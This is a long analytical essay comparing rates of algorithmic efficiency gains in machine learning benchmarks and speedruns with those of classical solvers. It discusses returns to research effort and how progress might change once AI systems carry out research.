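The most disputed factor is the gain from running operations faster. METR cites two estimates of the total gain since OpenAI trained GPT-2, by Whitfill and by Gundlach. Both put the saving in FLOP at 1.6–1.7x a year, or 27x to 41x over seven years. But Whitfill finds a 707x gain in speed on fixed hardware, whereas Gundlach finds a cost reduction of about 75x. Whitfill's total leaves a factor of roughly 20 for running the operations faster, for instance through lower precision. A forecaster who counts only FLOP would miss this factor, but extrapolating it would eventually overestimate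 the gains, because a chip can't be more than 100 percent busy.

The comparison also puts GPT-2 at a disadvantage, because the CORE score did not exist in 2019 and OpenAI could not have aimed for it, while nanochat's contributors tune their program to raise it. They also train on text that others selected for its educational value. Nanochat therefore measures how much cheaper it has become to reach GPT-2's score, including the benefit of better data, which the speedrun excludes.

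### DAWNBench

An earlier contest, Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, ranked programs from 2017 to March 2020 by how quickly and how cheaply they could train a network to 93 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown report that the cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60 in September 2017, less than a year after the organizers announced the contest.

That date must be a mistake, because Stanford DAWN's published results table lists the $2,323 entry under October 2017 and the $12.60 entry under September 2018. The size of the drop also depends on the starting point. The organizers submitted a second run in October 2017 that cost $1,113, and measured from that run, the drop is 88x. The final record, set in March 2020, was $7.43, so costs fell by a factor of about 100 in the first eleven months and by only 1.7x in the next eighteen.

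Most of the early fall did not come from new learning algorithms. The organizers had trained a large network, ResNet-152, on older GPUs, while the $12.60 entry used the smaller ResNet-50, a design from 2015, on one of Google's TPUs. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) found that the best entry for another image task owed its speed to a combination of low-precision hardware, software that supported it, and changes to the training procedure. Even so, the ImageNet entries it analyzed ran at as little as a tenth of their GPUs' peak speed. Hernandez and Brown counted the FLOP needed to reach almost the same accuracy and found a 10x reduction over about four years.

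Training time can even fall while the cost rises. In March 2020 a team from Alibaba trained ResNet-50 on one machine in 21 minutes and 38 seconds for $7.43. With the same network and software on sixteen machines, training took 2 minutes and 38 seconds, about an eighth of the time, and cost $14.42, nearly twice as much.

A contest with a fixed target also encourages entrants to optimize only for that target. The organizers tested fast-trained networks on about 2,800 new Flickr photographs, and the networks did about as well as an ordinary ResNet-50. But the organizers also found that tuning a network to reach a lower accuracy quickly can prevent it from reaching a higher one, so they recommended setting the accuracy threshold high.

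| Contest | Period | Saving in FLOP | Saving in time | Saving in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | May 2024 – March 2026 | about 28x | 31x | 31x at constant prices |
| nanochat | 2019 – January 2026 | about 21x | 55x | 589x |
| DAWNBench | October 2017 – September 2018 | – | 118x | 184x |

Of the three, only the speedrun kept the hardware constant, so only it resembles timing old and new solvers on one machine. The other two show how quickly the price of a trained model can fall when chips and software improve while rental prices drop.

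### Tests that wear out

Most machine learning tests become saturated too soon to produce such a record. Hernandez and Brown report that MNIST lasted 15 years but GLUE only nine months. FrontierMath Tier 4, a more recent test made up of very hard mathematics problems, lasted about 14 months. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5 percent on 50 problems in July 2025 to 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026. Epoch AI, which runs the test, then declared it saturated.

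How long a test lasts depends on how far models were from passing it when it came out and on how quickly developers increase their budgets, so these lifetimes don't necessarily show that algorithms are improving faster and faster. GLUE appeared in the same year as BERT, a much stronger language model than its predecessors. Models could also have passed a 1998 test within nine months if it had been easy enough.

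Researchers can still build a record of progress on a fixed task by going back to a replaced test. GPT-2 was long obsolete when Karpathy made its score a target, and AlexNet was obsolete when Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks to match it. This method cannot recover the progress made before a model first reached the target score.

### Gains before the first success

No earlier program could match AlexNet's score. Hernandez and Brown measure the 44x gain on ImageNet from AlexNet onward, so it excludes any computation AlexNet saved over scaling up the methods of 2011. They believe that such unmeasured gains are probably a larger part of progress than the measured ones, and may amount to 100x or more for a new capability.

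Hernandez and Brown illustrate this with AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals at Go. DQN, a system from 2013, learned to play simple video games. They guess that scaling up DQN to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. If so, the gain from DQN to AlphaGo was at least ten doublings, compared with the three they measured between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

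The argument is right that measuring from the first success leaves out some progress, but it doesn't establish how much, because nobody has trained a DQN to AlphaGo's level. The 1,000x figure also depends on using DQN, which wasn't designed for Go, as the reference algorithm. A comparison with the best Go programs of the time might give a much smaller number.

A worse reference algorithm can make the gain arbitrarily large. Hernandez and Brown consider the extreme case of brute-force search. Go has about 10^170 legal positions. If brute force needed one operation for each, and a modern program could learn the game with 10^23 operations, the gain would be a factor of 10^147, or 488 doublings. Spread over fifty years, that is almost ten doublings a year, about twenty times the rate of hardware. But no computer could ever have finished the brute-force search, so nobody saved that computation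 by finding a better method.

If the old method levels off below the new score, the gain isn't finite. Hernandez and Brown recommend plotting performance against compute for such comparisons, since a single factor can hide the shape of the curve. They also take the brute-force case as some support for the idea that efficiency often improves faster before a capability appears than afterwards. But the case is weak evidence for any particular rate, because almost all of the 488 doublings come from starting with a method no one would use.

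### Moving targets in classical computing

Some of the tasks used to measure progress in classical computing also change over time. The factoring records in Grace's survey are for increasingly long numbers. Chess ratings have no upper limit, and the leading programs' ratings come mostly from games against other recent programs. The organizers of the SAT contests replaced most of their instances from one contest to the next.

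Solver benchmarks also count some newly solved problems as speedups. Bixby gave failed runs a time of 30,000 seconds, so his total includes part of the gain from being able to solve a problem at all. Hernandez and Brown point out that they began measuring only after a network had reached the target score. Part of the difference between Bixby's benchmark and the ImageNet record therefore comes from whether they count progress made before the task was first solved.

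When tasks change, researchers can compare old and new results more easily for classical algorithms than for machine learning. An old chess program still runs, so testers can match it against a new one on the same machine. For factoring, formulas predict roughly how much more work a longer number takes, so researchers can compare a 222-digit record with a 120-digit one. A SAT instance from 2007 has the same answer today, so researchers can still use it to test new solvers.

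To repeat an old machine learning result, a researcher has to find the training data, rebuild the software and pay for the training run. Even then, no formula converts progress on recognizing handwritten digits into progress on language. Hernandez and Brown concede that a Moore's law for AI would be hard to measure because it would have to describe a moving frontier of problems rather than a single problem. They leave open how to add up gains as the field moves from one benchmark to the next.

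### The cost of an old ability and the arrival of a new one

Fixed-task measurements estimate how fast the time or computation needed for an existing ability falls. The ImageNet study, the speedrun, and solver timings on problems that both programs can finish all measure this, and it is where comparing solvers with machine learning makes most sense. The dates on which models pass new tests, and records for the largest number factored, show when new abilities arrived. That timing depends on budgets and hardware as well as algorithms, and in machine learning on data too.

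A forecaster can use the first kind of measurement to estimate when a small company will be able to afford a model that only a large laboratory can train today. It is much less useful for predicting what the large laboratory will be able to do by then. After a 600-fold fall in price, the $73 model is only about as capable as GPT-2. Someone who spent the original $43,000 on current methods would get a much better model, and a scaling law could predict its loss, but not which new tests it would pass. Similarly, a 50x speedup on MIP problems that programs could already solve in 2001 could not be used to predict when they would solve the five problems from a 2003 library that were still unsolved almost two decades later.

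## Whether a common cause explains similar rates

Solvers for several classical problems improved about as fast as hardware, and so did image recognition. A forecaster can extend that pattern to other fields only if the same cause produces it in all of them. Suppose two towns each grow by 3 percent a year, one because its port is expanding and the other because retirees like its climate. The matching rates wouldn't let a forecaster predict the growth of a third town, or of these two after the port closes.

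### Optimization problems that people pay for

Hernandez and Brown expect these fields to progress at similar rates when investment is similar, because all the fields work on optimization problems that people care about.

The description "an optimization problem of interest" fits, but it is too broad to predict a rate of progress. Linear programming is an optimization problem that companies have paid to solve for decades. Bixby's figures show its algorithms doubling in speed about every 16 months between 1988 and 2004. Figures from Koch and colleagues show them doubling about every six years between 2001 and 2020. The description applied in both periods, so something else must explain the difference.

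### Hardware as the common cause

The economist Robin Hanson looked for a cause in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013), a blog post that draws on a draft of Grace's survey. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and he believed that algorithms typically improved at between half and twice that rate. He found the similarity strange because huge companies develop hardware through closely coordinated internal research, while algorithms come from many small groups that watch and copy one another.

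Hanson considered four explanations for why hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates. He preferred the one in which faster hardware lets researchers try more ideas for algorithms, and he later added that people may already know better algorithms whose overhead is too large for small machines. He also considered the reverse, that better algorithms make each new generation of chips possible, but that was not the story he had heard. A third possibility was that digital technologies improve fast because engineers can reason about them formally, but many digital technologies don't improve fast. The fourth was that both fields benefit from better software tools, but practitioners rarely give the tools much credit.

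Matthew Barnett makes a similar argument in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. He lists three sources of algorithmic progress: theoretical insights that developers can adopt quickly, insights that they can adopt only once hardware is fast enough, and experiments with new algorithms, which may take a lot of computation. Only the last two are reasons to expect algorithms to keep pace with hardware, because both depend on it. Barnett recommends accepting this conclusion only tentatively.

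The time leap experiment helps separate these sources for SAT. The new solvers solved more instances on the 1999 computer than the old solvers Grasp and siege, so they did not need modern hardware to do well. Waiting for faster machines therefore explains little of the progress in SAT, though faster machines may have helped developers find the new methods by letting them run more tests. Waiting for hardware seems to matter much more in language models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute close to 90 percent of the efficiency gain by 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to methods whose advantage grows with compute.

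Hanson's theory also led him to expect progress to slow in serial algorithms and continue in parallel ones, because computers had almost stopped getting faster at carrying out one step after another but were still getting better at doing many steps in parallel. Later records for LP roughly fit this prediction. Machines doubled in speed about every 18 months in Bixby's record up to 2004, but took more than four years to double in the later study by Koch and colleagues. Progress in LP algorithms slowed even more. Neural networks, which run on highly parallel GPUs, kept improving quickly.

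However, Bixby had described the stagnation in LP a year before Hanson wrote, so this part of the prediction was not entirely new. MIP fits the prediction less well. Direct comparisons of old and new solvers give one doubling about every 2.6 years for 1991–2007 and every 3.4 years for 2001–2020, a much milder slowdown than hardware's. Also, according to Bixby, the basic MIP methods in commercial solvers hardly changed between the 1970s and the late 1990s, even though computers were getting faster rapidly. If hardware were the main cause, those methods should have improved during that period.

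Hanson's theory also doesn't explain why a doubling of hardware should bring one doubling of algorithmic efficiency, rather than a tenth of a doubling or ten doublings. Nor does it imply that machine learning will have the same ratio as the solvers. AI developers have increased their compute much faster than hardware has improved, by spending more. If compute for experiments grew 5x a year, like that of the largest training runs, it doubled 4.6 times for every doubling of hardware. The same cause could then produce the high ratios for language models, and a forecaster who expected a ratio near 1 would be wrong even if the theory were right.

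### How selection could produce a match

Similar rates may have no common cause if people mostly compare fields in which progress was easy to see. Grace recommends trusting competitions more than retrospective analyses, and problems that someone singled out early more than problems chosen after they had improved. In her material on SAT, the retrospective surveys showed much faster progress than the contests did. She also warns that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones that people care about. For example, it is easier to measure voice recognition in one setting than to measure the range of settings in which it works.

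One weakness of Hanson's evidence is that people picked the examples to show how much algorithms matter. He quotes a claim that in 30 years, hardware sped up simulations of many bodies attracting one another by a factor of 10^7 and software by 10^10, a ratio of 1.4 between the exponents. For certain large systems of linear equations, the figures over 25 years are 10^4 and 10^6, a ratio of 1.5. He also quotes the White House advisers' production-planning example, which improved far more than the average linear program.

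Sherry and Thompson's survey suggests how misleading such examples could be. It found that 30 percent of algorithm families improved faster than hardware on problems with a million items. Someone who heard mainly about those families would wrongly conclude that algorithms generally keep up with hardware.

Benchmark organizers also replace problems that have become too easy, which can remove the problems that improve fastest. If nobody reports the fields that make no progress and the easiest problems keep dropping out, the remaining records will tend to show moderate, steady progress, whatever its cause.

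Selection affects machine learning too. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that heavily funded problems may be the ones where progress was already under way. This bias makes the match between machine learning and the solvers weaker evidence of a common cause, though it doesn't show that the two differ. The records are still useful for forecasting a field that is already improving quickly because, as Grace notes, an optimistic sample can give a better picture of the high end of progress.

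Even a representative sample of solvers might be the wrong comparison for machine learning. Younger fields of computer science might resemble it more closely. In much solver research, specialists refine methods for one narrow problem, while the Transformer was a fairly simple design that turned out to work on many tasks. The contrast is weaker for ImageNet, where researchers also refined their methods for one dataset. Barnett concludes that the ImageNet rate probably overstates general progress.

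### Progress per unit of research effort

Equal rates would be less impressive if one field had needed far more additional researchers than the other to sustain its rate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to estimate how much efficiency each field gained from additional research. They used an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced for productivity:

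growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. A larger β means further gains get harder to find as efficiency rises, and a larger λ means additional effort speeds up progress more. If effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio, called the return to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort.

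Their best data come from Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. They counted a gain of about 100 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency, and measured effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network of computers developers use to try out changes. The fit gives β = 0.48 and λ = 0.39, so the return is about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.15. Each time Stockfish's efficiency doubles, developers need about 2.3 times as many tests to keep progressing at the same rate.

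Because Fishtest runs experiments, this is also some evidence for Barnett's idea that experimentation drives progress. The effect of testing is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas. The return also depends on the rating conversion. Grace reports a figure from chess forums of 60 points per doubling, which would give a return of about 1.4 for the same ratings.

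A simpler method divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. For Stockfish, this gives 55 percent divided by 23 percent, or 2.4, about three times the fitted value. The simple method fails when progress doesn't depend only on growth in effort. If developers had run the same number of tests every day for a decade, the program would still have improved, and dividing by zero growth in effort would have given an infinite return.

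For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the total gain, so they combined it with broad prior assumptions. They measured effort by the number of authors publishing on each subject. The table gives their estimates and the doubling times implied by the growth rates in author numbers. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, efficiency means how much experience a program needs.

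| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Return (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

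These counts make the match between ImageNet and integer programming look more like a coincidence. In the retraining study, efficiency on ImageNet doubled every 16 months, and in Bixby's benchmark, MIP solvers doubled in speed every 13 months. But the number of authors in vision doubled about every 13 months, while the number in LP, the closest field in the table to MIP, took more than nine years to double. If efficiency depended on effort in the same way in both fields, vision should have improved much faster than MIP. The two rates would also stop matching once the number of vision researchers grew more slowly.

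The fields might still have the same return, even though their rates differ. Any return between 1.3 and 2.4 lies within all four intervals. SAT looks like an exception mainly because Erdil and colleagues assumed that its solvers doubled in efficiency every two years. They based this on Moore's law and the time leap study's finding of rough parity between algorithms and hardware. But the machines in that study probably differed in speed by much less than Moore's law implies. If so, SAT solvers doubled in efficiency only about every four years, and simple division gives a return of about 2 instead of 4.2.

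Overlap between intervals this wide is weak support for a shared return, because the intervals for many unrelated fields would also overlap. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still takes from this study a single return of about 1.25 for software. It allows for roughly a factor of ten of uncertainty in the parameter it derives from that number.

The way researchers count effort can affect the estimated return as much as the progress does. For vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose work also involved deep learning, a field that was still small in 2012. That count grew quickly partly because it started so low, and counting all vision researchers would probably give a higher return. Erdil and colleagues warn about this problem. Even with 66 years of data on productivity in the whole US economy, they could not rule out that the usual measure of research effort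 had no effect (p = 0.13).

The estimated return also changes if input is measured in money. Hernandez and Brown think that rising investment was probably important in sustaining AI's progress. They cite figures showing that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and that investment through public offerings and acquisitions rose from $5 billion to $23 billion. The total grew about fivefold, doubling every two and a half years. Dividing growth rates gives ImageNet a return of 1.9 with these dollars as the input and 0.8 with the number of authors in the table. Most of the dollars had nothing to do with ImageNet, so 1.9 is not a serious estimate, but it shows how easily the choice of measure can move the return from below 1 to above it.

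Hardware has needed growing effort too. Hernandez and Brown quote economists who found that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is about four doublings of researchers in more than four decades, during which chip density doubled about twenty times. By this count, hardware gained about five doublings for each doubling of researchers, more than the median for any field in the table. A ratio of 1 between algorithms and hardware therefore doesn't mean that research was equally productive in both.

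### Ceilings and stores of improvements

Progress also depends on how many improvements remain to be found. Steven Byrnes describes a dispute about this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. One view, which he loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that machine learning researchers quickly come close to the best efficiency possible with their data and hardware, unless they switch to a fundamentally different approach. The opposing view is that every approach leaves many possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together save orders of magnitude of compute.

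The dispute matters for Hanson's theory. If researchers are always near a limit that faster hardware raises, algorithmic progress has to follow hardware progress. If many improvements remain to be found, the pace depends on how many people are looking, and any match with hardware progress needs another explanation.

Byrnes believes that the evidence from language models supports the ceiling view, because he finds that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. Work on fitting a program to its chips also has a clear limit, since developers can't, for example, store a number in less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that such work might make a careless early program 20 times faster, but might speed up a program that developers had already improved for months by only about 3 times. Developers also have to redo much of this work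 whenever the hardware changes, so they can stay busy for years without making better use of their chips.

The older records mostly support the idea of a store of unused improvements. Around 2000, SAT programmers were getting far less from their machines than was possible, and MIP vendors left published ideas unused for decades. Byrnes concedes that the ImageNet record may also count against his own case. Some textbook problems, such as finding the largest sum in a list, do have a hard limit on how far algorithms can improve. But experts are poor at recognizing such limits. In the mid-1980s, they wrongly judged that LP algorithms had reached theirs.

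Byrnes calls his comparison weak evidence, partly because he is mainly interested in a future kind of AI that would not be a language model. The two views are also hard to tell apart, because the ceiling view exempts fundamentally new approaches. For example, whether LSTM researchers were near their ceiling or had missed an enormous improvement depends on whether one counts the Transformer as a new approach or as a better way to predict text.

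### When AI does the research

All these records come from periods when people did almost all the research. Grace expected rates to change once AI took over the research, so she wanted to know how progress depends on effort. She collected mostly data on results because effort is hard to measure. Even when a chess program has a single author, nobody knows how many hours that person spent or how many of the ideas came from other people.

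Based on the equation that Erdil and colleagues used and the values for Stockfish, a one-time tenfold increase in testing might at first make progress about 2.5 times as fast. The pace would then fall as improvements became harder to find, and return to its old level once efficiency had risen about 6.7-fold.

If AI systems do the research, a gain in efficiency can itself increase the effort. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and every doubling of efficiency lets developers run twice as many AI researchers. Then I grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

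growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if the return is above 1 (λ is larger than β) and slows down if it is below 1. Stockfish's return of 0.8 would mean a slowdown, but its standard error is too large to rule out a return of 1. The medians for the other four fields would mean acceleration, though only SAT's interval lies entirely above 1, and that estimate depends on the doubtful two-year doubling. The calculation also assumes that models come to need less compute to run as well as to train.

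In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho notes that published estimates of the return for AI software also fall on both sides of 1. These estimates are based on efficiency rising 3x a year. His own guess of 10x would raise the return, by a factor of about 2.1 if one simply divides the growth rates. But he thinks the gains attributed to researchers may also include some that came from larger training runs, in which case AI researchers would achieve less without more training compute. Hanson similarly wrote in 2013 that self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains if hardware was the real cause of progress. Ho leans toward expecting strong compute bottlenecks, but still sees a roughly 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

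AI systems have already improved training methods in the nanoGPT speedrun, but Recursive AI and Prime Intellect report gains of only 2 or 3 percent. Contestants had already spent about two years on the speedrun, so people would probably have made only small gains too. METR roughly estimates that Recursive AI's claimed improvement would have cost about $7,000 in human labor. To tell whether AI has changed the return to research, one would also need to know what the automated search cost and how many such gains the same money would keep buying.
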